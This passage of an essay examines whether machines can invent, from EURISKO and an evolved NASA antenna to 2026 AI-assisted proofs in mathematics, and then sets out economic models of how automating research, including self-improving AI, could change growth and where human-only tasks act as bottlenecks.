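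Their evidence showed that researchers were adopting the method, but not that it made them more inventive. A method of inventing also doesn't exempt a field from diminishing returns. Corn breeders kept using hybrids for decades, yet Bloom and colleagues found that their research became far less productive over that time. To keep growth high for long, deep learning would have to keep improving as a method or do the work of researchers itself.

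### Early machine designers

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat came close to building an inventor around 1980. His program EURISKO contained rules of thumb for finding new ideas and rules for improving those rules. In 1981 he used it to prepare for the national tournament of a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships. EURISKO tested designs in thousands of simulated battles and settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armed, a design no human player had thought sensible. The fleet won, and the organisers changed the rules. Lenat won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

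Lenat went through EURISKO's results about every twelve hours and discarded the unpromising ones. He credited about 60 per cent of the victory to himself and 40 per cent to the program, and thought that neither could have won alone.

An earlier program of his, AM, even chose its own problems. It started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, scored possible lines of work for interest, and pursued those with the highest scores. It arrived at prime numbers, and then at the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians had known since 1742. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM had done well partly because its programming language was so close to mathematics that small changes to a piece of code often produced a meaningful new concept. So a machine in the 1970s could choose its own goals in a very limited sense, but not goals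 that led to anything new and important.

A stronger case is an antenna that flew on a 2006 mission with three small satellites. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had a computer evolve it. The program began with random arrangements of bent wire and simulated how well each would send and receive radio signals. It kept the best, then combined and altered them to make the next generation. After many generations it produced something that looks like a bent paper clip. In tests, a pair of these antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the conventional design. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the team changed the requirements and had a new antenna in about a month.

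The antenna was a complete invention, but people had set the goal, written the simulator, and decided how to score a design. They had also limited the search to bent wires, so the same program could not have designed a better battery.

AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, performs one step in designing a computer chip. It arranges the chip's large blocks, such as memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded, and it learns to do this by trial and error. According to Google, it takes under six hours to do work that takes engineers months, and the company has used it for several generations of its AI chips. Engineers still design the circuits and carry out the other stages.

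Other specialists dispute how well AlphaChip performs that step. Andrew Kahng, Igor Markov and others reported that older software did as well or better in their comparisons. Google replied that the tests had left out training on earlier chips, which its method depends on. AlphaChip's place in the table would be the same whoever is right.

### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest example of a machine that solves problems people set is Google's Cogentic, a system of many cooperating AI agents built on Gemini 4. On 25 November 2026, Google Research posted six papers that Cogentic had produced. It worked from the bare problem statements, and no human mathematician took part, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*). One paper improves the proven limit on how long a computer needs to split a large number into its prime factors if it may make random choices,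 the first improvement since 1992. Another finds approximate solutions to a class of two-player games with a smaller error than any earlier efficient method.

The factoring result won't make factoring faster in practice, because methods without a proven limit on their running time are already faster. But Cogentic covered a wider range of subjects than the NASA program, which could search only among bent wires. Cogentic produced new results in number theory, game theory and the theory of networks.

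A week later Google DeepMind posted a result with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Every ordinary whole number has only one factorisation into primes. This fails in many larger number systems, and mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups, including the average number of elements that give the identity when five copies are combined. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that the new proof gives an average of exactly 2 for one family of number systems, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted, and that Cogentic generated the arguments. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for three in 1971. For five, nobody had even shown that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini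 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Pagano guided the work, so the result is slightly weaker evidence of independent invention than the six papers, although it is more important mathematically.

People contributed more to the most famous result of the year. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from the expected pattern. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then produced dozens of steps that astonished him. His example is its choice of how long to make a chain of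 constructions, which serves the same purpose as a device that an older proof relied on and that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it by the next day. The proof therefore came from a partnership in which Claude did far more than a single step but did not start from the problem statement alone.

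Claude had already attempted the Riemann hypothesis without a mathematician to guide it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, 30 tried and failed to find new ones, and most of the rest checked the work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

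The second attempt produced a partial result that nobody had asked for, though it didn't prove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent, then searched the literature to check that the result was new and offered to write it up. This is close to choosing a goal, since Claude recognised that a by-product of its work was worth pursuing. But Sumner had chosen the subject, and the result partly answered his question.

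Claude reached its result by combining a recent line of work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000. If rearranging other people's ideas didn't count as invention, most human inventors would be excluded too, since calculus and the steam engine also combined earlier work. But credit is a concern, because the people who supply the ideas for a machine's result may not be part of the project. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had shown that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had started on the proof after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported.

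Another objection is that a proof has to give people insight, and these proofs don't. De Toffoli and Duede argue this in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich acknowledges that he doesn't understand the Riemann proof yet, though he expects it to convince him. "But I have to do the work," he says in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026).

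The objection matters less for invention than for mathematics as a human pursuit. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption whether or not anyone understands the proof. But earlier ideas also help people find later ones, and a proof that nobody understands gives human researchers little to build on, so it may at first be more useful to other machines than to them.

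### Protein design

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check the answer, whereas in biology somebody has to make and test a new design. AI models can now design proteins that do not exist in nature. One of the best known is RFdiffusion, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published in 2023. Researchers often use such models to design proteins that attach to particular target molecules, which is how many drugs work.

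People choose the target and often the spot where the protein should attach. RFdiffusion generates a shape to fit. A second program supplies a sequence of building blocks that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts whether it will. Researchers then make and test the most promising designs, many of which fail.

Failed designs matter less when a laboratory can test many candidates. A protein that attaches to its target as intended fully solves the problem the program was set, but it is only a first step towards a medicine. Programs that design proteins also do a smaller share of the work than Cogentic did, because only laboratory tests can show which designs work.

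### Who counts as an inventor in law

Courts have considered whether a machine can be an inventor under patent law. In 2018 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler began applying for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor and said he had contributed to neither idea. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022, because the law defines an inventor as an "individual" and the court took that to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an application has merit.

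In its guidance of November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. Nobody can patent an invention unless a person conceived it, meaning that the person formed a definite idea of the complete, working thing.

These rules determine who can own a patent, however much of the work a machine did, so the rulings don't show what DABUS did. The British judges assumed for the purposes of the case that DABUS had made the inventions, and Thaler still lost. The names on patents are also poor evidence of a machine's contribution. In 2005 the American patent office granted John Koza and two colleagues a patent on industrial controllers that an evolutionary program had helped to design, and the patent lists only the three people. Anyone who wants a patent today has a reason to emphasise the human share of the work, while Thaler, who wanted to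 test the law, had a reason to play it down.

### How much of the claim survives

The broadest claim, that no machine has ever produced a complete invention, has been false at least since the evolved antenna. EURISKO might have already disproved it in 1981, depending on how much credit Lenat gets. Both programs were forms of AI, so this is consistent with Harari's claim, which is only that AI was the first technology to have ideas. But it shows that this ability predates the chatbots of the 2020s.

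A narrower version of the claim, that no machine could take an important open problem from anywhere in a broad field and solve it, held in every field until 2026. Machines that produced complete inventions did so in small areas that people had marked out, using simulators or scoring rules built for the purpose. In mathematics that changed within a few months. In July 2026, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes as decades old. By late November Cogentic was working from problem statements alone. In fields that depend on experiments, the narrower claim is still mostly true, because programs such as RFdiffusion handle only one kind of problem.

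In Harari's coffee machine example, nobody sets the machine's goal. As of December 2026, no machine had made an important invention that way. AM's choices led only to known mathematics, and Claude's unrequested result came from a request to work on the same subject. But machines don't need to choose their own goals to speed up progress. People already have far more unsolved problems than they can work on, so a machine that solves the ones it is given would add to research effort.

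Up to 2025, machines took over one step of research after another, while people did nearly all the rest. American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year throughout. This is useful evidence about automating parts of research, but no comparable record exists for an economy in which machines do all the research.

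## What do the models predict if machines do the research?

Most economic models of research done by machines keep the idea production function and change what research effort, L, consists of. The models' predictions range from no lasting change in growth to a singularity within a few years. The outcome depends mainly on whether people still have to do some of the tasks and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

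### Partial automation and steady growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion and colleagues treat research as a large set of tasks, such as finding earlier papers, ordering supplies, sequencing genomes and solving equations. Machines can do some of these tasks, and people must do the rest. In the main version of the model every task is essential, so a laboratory can't make up for a lack of experiments by analysing its old data more thoroughly. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1.

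Suppose 1,000 researchers divide their time evenly among 100 tasks, ten to each. If machines take over 50 of the tasks, the other 50 get 20 researchers each. People can build more machines but can't add researchers, so the human tasks soon limit the speed of research to about twice what it was. This has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers once. With β at 3.1, technology ends up about 25 per cent higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change.

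A lasting rise in growth requires automation to continue. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the number of researchers per remaining task keeps growing, even if the total number of researchers doesn't. Long-run growth is then

g = λ(n + a)/β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and a is the extra growth in researchers per task that comes from automation.

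In an example from New Things Under the Sun, machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, so after a century people do only a tenth of the original tasks. If no task can stand in for another, a is also 2.3 per cent. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and the number of researchers growing by 4 per cent a year, technology then grows by 2.0 per cent a year instead of 1.3. This growth rate stays the same as the machines' share of tasks rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Even with a constant number of researchers, technology would keep growing by 0.7 per cent a year.

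This is consistent with the view that research tools helped keep American growth from falling below 2 per cent. But in the model, the last task to be automated matters far more than the earlier ones, which is a reason not to extend that record to full automation.

The results change if tasks are easier to substitute for one another. When σ is 1, even a one-off increase in the share of tasks that are automated raises long-run growth. When σ is above 1, growth explodes without any further automation, because society can keep adding machines and do without researchers. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat a σ below 1 as the natural case.

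### When machines do every task

Once machines do all the tasks, research effort no longer depends on the number of people. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, society then builds machine researchers as it builds other equipment. Technology in the model reaches a singularity if β is below 1, but growth slows if β is well above 1, even though machines do everything.

The reason is easiest to see with a fixed number of chips. AI research labour is computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software. If the machines are improving that same software, its efficiency is A, and research effort is

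L = CA

Ord shows what happens when this replaces L in the idea production function:

1. Put CA in place of L, which gives dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β).
2. Collect the powers of A, which gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
3. Divide by A to get the growth rate, g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

Better software now raises growth by adding to the machine workforce and lowers it by using up the easier improvements. The size of the first effect depends on λ, and the size of the second depends on β. If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and A becomes infinite in finite time. If they are equal, the growth rate is constant. If β is greater, it falls toward zero.

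The table shows how long successive doublings would take if AI software were as hard to improve as some of the technologies economists have studied. It assumes that λ is 1, computing power is constant, and the first doubling takes a year.

| As hard to improve as | β | Each doubling takes | The fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 0.57 times as long as the last | 6 weeks |
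| The dividing line | 1 | As long as the last | 1 year |
| Chess engines | 1.25 | 1.2 times as long as the last | 2 years |
| The whole economy | 3.1 | 4.3 times as long as the last | 340 years |

With the β for chips, the doubling times add up to two years and four months, and the model reaches a singularity at that point. Progress almost stops soon after the machines start if the model uses the β for the whole economy instead. The β that matters here is the one for AI software, and neither of these is an estimate of it.

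Good's conclusion therefore needs more than his premise that each machine could design a better one. That premise also holds in the bottom row of the table, where the fifth doubling takes more than three centuries. An explosion also requires λ to exceed β, so that better machines add to research effort faster than the next improvement gets harder. This condition is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but in a form that researchers can try to measure. Aghion and colleagues make it explicit in their model of self-improving AI, where the rate of improvement equals A^(1+ω) and intelligence explodes only if ω is above zero. In the model with a fixed number of chips, ω is λ − β.

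Growth explodes if the ratio λ/β is above 1. The speed of the explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, about which historical data provide little evidence. If the first doubling takes a year, the singularity comes 3.4 years after the start with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but 29 years after the start with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, even though the ratio is 2 in both cases.

Both parameters could also change when machines replace people. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ might be higher, because extra computing power can make systems larger as well as more numerous, whereas extra human researchers are always separate brains that communicate slowly. They also cite a model by Ajay Agrawal and two co-authors in which discoveries combine existing ideas, so large AI models might face a lower β because they can consider more ideas at once. But Aghion and colleagues, comparing research to fishing,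 write that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas left to discover.

Ray Solomonoff had already substituted CA for L in 1985, and Hans Moravec did so around 2000, in models where AI speeds up the improvement of computer hardware. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an *intelligence* explosion, because A measures how much work the AI gets from each chip, not how clever it is. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli tries to account for this with a model in which AI becomes both more efficient, which works like population growth among the machine researchers, and more capable, which increases the share of AI research tasks it can do.

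### Output that buys more researchers

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is constant. In reality, better technology raises output, and a richer society can buy more chips. This is the economic feedback loop. Kremer's loop of people, ideas and food was an earlier version, and it ended when richer families began to have fewer children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates this change to around 1880.

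Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop, because a society that gets richer can build more AI systems whether or not it has more children. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and concluded that it was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. The experts in the survey he relied on were much more sceptical, and all thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. However, the survey gave them recent growth figures and did not mention AI.

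New Things Under the Sun illustrates the loop with its staircase of technology. Suppose each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before, but also lets society build ten times as many robot inventors for the next. Each step then takes a fifth as long as the last. If one step takes a century, the following ones take 20 years, 4 years and under a year. If the number of robots less than doubled with each step, progress would slow down instead.

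For a real economy, the question is how many more machines each improvement in technology eventually leads to. Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income and capital 40 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 1 per cent. If society saves a constant share of its income, the capital stock eventually grows by 1 per cent too, which adds another 0.4 per cent to output. That leads to 0.4 per cent more capital, which adds 0.16 per cent to output, and so on. The total increase in output is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 per cent.

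If machines do all the research, and society spends a constant share of output on them, research effort rises by the same 1.67 per cent. But with β at 3.1, research effort has to rise by 3.1 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in technology to stop growth from slowing, and the loop provides only about half of that. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion with a simpler model in which output rises only in proportion to technology. With the usual estimates for the whole economy, automating research alone would not make growth explode, or even keep it constant without population growth.

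Automating research could still make a large difference. In their model, it raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to a half, and growth could be much faster for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips had been doubling every ten months. If that continued for three years and all the chips were used for research, people and machines together would provide about 13 times the research effort of people alone. That would eventually more than double the level of technology if λ/β is 0.32.

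The loop gets stronger if machines also produce goods. When labour's share of income is 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 1.67 per cent. At a labour share of 0.32, it raises output by 3.1 per cent, which is just enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) express the same threshold in terms of capital. Growth explodes if 1 per cent more capital, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68 per cent. If machines could do every job, the increase would be about 1 per cent, because twice as many machines could produce roughly twice as much.

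If AI could do workers' jobs, output could grow very fast even if nobody invented anything. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI system able to do the work of an average American worker might cost about $15,000. An economy that saved 20 per cent of its output could then add machines and AI workers quickly enough to grow by 30 per cent a year without any improvement in technology. The cost estimate is based on 2023 chip prices and a rough guess at how much computation the brain does, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain. If technology also improved, growth would speed up. Trammell and Korinek describe a stock of robots that doubles in one year and triples in the next, so that the growth rate keeps rising but never reaches a singularity.

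Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate, partly because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### A network of research fields

The most important difference between fields here is that chips have a far lower β than most technologies, and better chips would help machine researchers in every other field. A single β for the whole economy hides this, so *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

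The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips let machines do more work, including research on software and chips. In the economic loop, better technology of any kind raises output, which pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

One way to check this condition is to follow a 1 per cent increase in machine effort around the network. Machine effort is the number of chips times chip quality times software efficiency. The calculation sets β to 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, λ and σ to 1, and labour's share of income to 0.6. If machines do a share f of the work in a field, 1 per cent more machine effort then raises the field's total effort by f per cent and eventually raises its technology by f/β per cent.

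1. In software research, efficiency rises by f/1 per cent, and machine effort rises by the same amount.
2. In hardware research, the quality of chips rises by f/0.2 per cent, or 5f.
3. In general research, technology rises by f/3.1 per cent. Reinvestment turns this into a rise of f/(3.1 × 0.6) per cent in output, and so in the number of chips. That is about 0.54f.
4. In the production of goods, machines do a share f of the work that labour used to do. Output rises by 0.6f per cent at first and by f per cent after reinvestment.

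If these additions come to more than the original 1 per cent, each trip around the network brings back a larger increase than the one before. Growth therefore explodes if

f(software) + 5 f(hardware) + 0.54 f(general) + f(goods) > 1

The thresholds are surprisingly low, and they match those of Davidson and colleagues:

| What machines automate | Sum | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
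| Every kind of research, and the production of goods | 7.54f | 13 per cent |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17 per cent |
| Hardware research alone | 5f | 20 per cent |
| Software research alone | f | Not reached: 100 per cent gives steady growth |
| General research alone | 0.54f | Not reached |

Aghion and colleagues had already shown that an economy can reach a singularity without full automation when σ is 1. Their condition for a single research sector matches the one for general research here. With a β of 3.1, that sector can't produce explosive growth on its own, so the low thresholds come from adding AI software and hardware to the model.

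Davidson and colleagues also simulated the case that AI companies seem most likely to bring about first, in which machines do all software research but only 5 per cent of the work everywhere else. Software contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which alone would give steady growth. The other three activities add 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware. When the model was set to match recent trends in AI progress, this addition produced a singularity within six years. The baseline assumes no bottlenecks, meaning that machines can always make up for a shortage of human work.

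### How firm are the thresholds?

The result depends heavily on the β for hardware. Measuring chips by their usefulness instead of their number of transistors could raise it from 0.2 to 0.6, as in the earlier example. The threshold for hardware research alone would then rise from 20 to 60 per cent, and the threshold for automation everywhere from 13 to 24 per cent. Growth would still explode in the six-year scenario, with a sum of 1.16. It would also explode if hardware kept its β of 0.2 but software had the same β as chess engines, 1.25. With both changes, the sum would fall to 0.96 and growth wouldn't explode.

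The six-year estimate is less certain than the thresholds. Dividing λ and every β by ten would not change the thresholds, because the condition depends only on their ratios. But the explosion would take about ten times as long from the same starting growth rates.

Some growth theories rule out this kind of explosion. In Young's model, extra researchers working at the same time add so little that growth has a maximum rate. Trammell and Korinek point out that machine researchers would only bring growth closer to that maximum, unless technological advances also made it easier to divide research among many machines.

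In Schumpeterian models, growth could stall because firms lose the incentive to invent. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from a new product until a better one replaces it. If machines kept producing better products almost immediately, the firm would have no time to earn back its costs. Aghion and colleagues model a case in which each innovation needs a first step that machines can do and a second step that people must do. As the machines get faster, the reward for the human step shrinks towards zero, and innovation tapers off. This is a good objection to a forecast about competing private firms, but it applies less where a government pays for research directly, or where a company improves AI for its own use and keeps the improvements secret.

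A more basic problem is the assumption that σ equals 1. With that assumption, if machines do 20 per cent of the work in hardware research, every doubling of machine effort raises total effort by 15 per cent, however many machines there already are. A thousandfold increase in machine effort would make hardware research four times as fast, even with the same human engineers still doing 80 per cent of the tasks.

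The history of chip design gives some reason to doubt this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips already run better tools for designing chips. Engineers have used software to lay out and check circuits for decades. By a simple count of tasks, machines may well have passed 20 per cent of chip design long ago, yet progress in chips did not explode. Perhaps this count overstates the machines' share of the work, because software took over the tasks that were easiest to specify. Or perhaps the engineers' remaining tasks limited overall progress, in which case σ is below 1 and no fixed share short of 100 per cent is enough for an explosion. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

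## How much do the tasks that machines cannot do slow growth?

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds for explosive growth assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is lower, the tasks that only people can do act as weak links. How much they limit output depends on how many remain and how low σ is.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose a project has ten steps, done one after another, and each takes a team ten days. The project takes 100 days. If machines make five of the steps instant, it takes 50 days, so output doubles. If they make nine instant, the project still takes ten days because the team has to do the last step, so output rises only tenfold.

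This assumes that the teams from the automated steps stop working. The gains are much larger if they help with the remaining steps and twice as many people can finish a step in half the time. With five steps left, two teams work on each, the project takes 25 days, and output rises fourfold. With one step left, ten teams finish it in a day, and output rises a hundredfold.

The project behaves like an economy with σ = 0.5. For any σ below 1, suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of spending become free. Output is then multiplied by

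(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay put, or

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)) if they all move to the remaining tasks.

| σ | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90 per cent free, workers stay | 90 per cent free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The top row covers the laboratory from the previous section, which only doubled its speed when machines took over half its tasks. The gains grow without limit as σ approaches 1.

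In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits for σ, because they also include the effect of firms automating new tasks.

Spending on computers supports the same conclusion. If computing could easily replace the other things firms need, firms would spend a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. This is good evidence that cheap computing could not replace the other things firms needed. It is weaker evidence about AI, which might itself replace some of them.

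When tasks substitute poorly for one another (a low σ), even perfect machines add little if they do only some of the work. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, is free. Output would then rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

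These figures assume that the displaced workers do not move into physical jobs. If they did, and the number of people in those jobs doubled, output at σ = 0.5 would double instead of rising by half.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones makes the same point with transistors. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links could delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. Large gains require people to automate nearly every link, but someone can do damage by breaking only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

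### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link model to work out where American productivity growth came from. In their model, machines get better at the tasks they do, people get better at theirs, and other changes, such as higher product quality, raise the output of both. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply. The worker and the machine cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does.

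This gives an equation for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is human improvement plus the other changes. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, and Jones and Tonetti divide it up as follows:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
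2. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. This concentrated workers on fewer tasks, which at σ = 0.3 raises their productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year.
3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves a baseline of −0.1 per cent.
4. Better machines therefore have to account for all the growth in TFP. Since capital received about 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

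The baseline is an upper limit, and 3.6 points is a lower limit. Both depend on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are often easy for machines.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 1.7 per cent in step 2, because no statistical agency counts automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was at roughly ten-year intervals. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023.

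If machines took over tasks at only half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 per cent, leaving almost nothing to attribute to better machines. The estimates are also doubtful because the published instructions for the car industry have ChatGPT consider what fraction of *farms* have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would expose random errors but not a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

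Their best-known result is that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 per cent. The estimated loss is at least 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and more than 100 per cent if σ is 0.5. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly without new uses for them, which is doubtful.

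In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Machines also improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector, compared with at least 3 in the March version used here. Jones and Tonetti warned in the January version that the numbers would change and called ChatGPT's estimates the "weak link" in the results.

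*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of its February talk, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. This is closer to 87 per cent than it looks, since a loss of one percentage point a year is about half of the 2 per cent growth in income per person.

### Why electricity and computers did not lift growth above 2 per cent

Suppose machines do five of the steps in the ten-step project at the same speed as people. Doubling their speed cuts the project from 100 days to 75. Doubling it again saves only 12.5 days, and the next doubling saves about six. However fast the machines get, the project never takes less than 50 days. To keep cutting the time at the same pace, machines have to take over a sixth step, then a seventh.

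Major inventions improved existing machines and let machines do new tasks. On Jones and Tonetti's account, the improvements alone would have contributed less and less to growth, because the tasks that machines already did took up a shrinking share of total spending as they got cheaper. New tasks kept that share from falling. Capital received about a third of business income in 1950, 1975 and 2000, so faster-improving machines continued to matter about as much to growth as before. Computers therefore helped sustain 2 per cent growth without raising it, and electricity may have done the same.

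The explanation is better supported for computers than for electricity, because the data begin in 1950, when most American homes and factories already had electric power. It also doesn't explain why machines took over tasks at a steady pace. Charles Jones's earlier work suggests a possible reason. If the share of people doing research rose as ideas got harder to find, the two trends could have offset each other and kept new kinds of automation coming at about the same rate.

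### Slow growth until 2075, or infinite income by 2060

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. One simulation assumes that machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business as a whole, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

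| | Like American business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Later growth | 2.5 per cent by 2075 | Nearly 10 per cent by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not this century | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 per cent of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task. If they can't, it eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

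The slower simulation is also closer to an explosion than its results suggest. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a single number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1, even with a constant population. In the March version, this number is 0.95, and growth would very slowly approach 19 per cent a year.

In the January version, the loop was above the dividing line, and growth rose to at least 5 per cent in every case. Output was 4 per cent above its old path by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. Two months of revisions changed the long-run prediction from explosive growth to very fast but steady growth, while both versions imply modest gains over the next few decades, so the model is more informative about those decades than about the long run.

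The dates in the faster simulation are hard to take literally, because its growth rate in 2020 is already about twice the usual rate. The simulation is mainly useful for showing that weak links can delay a growth explosion by decades, even when the feedback loop is about twice as strong as it needs to be.

### Weak links inside research

Jones and Tonetti treat research as one more thing that output can buy. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models the research itself, with a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

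Most of his examples use the equivalent of σ = 0.5. He bases this partly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about that value in the typical field. The study looked at how people combine in teams, so it is only indirect evidence about how people combine with machines.

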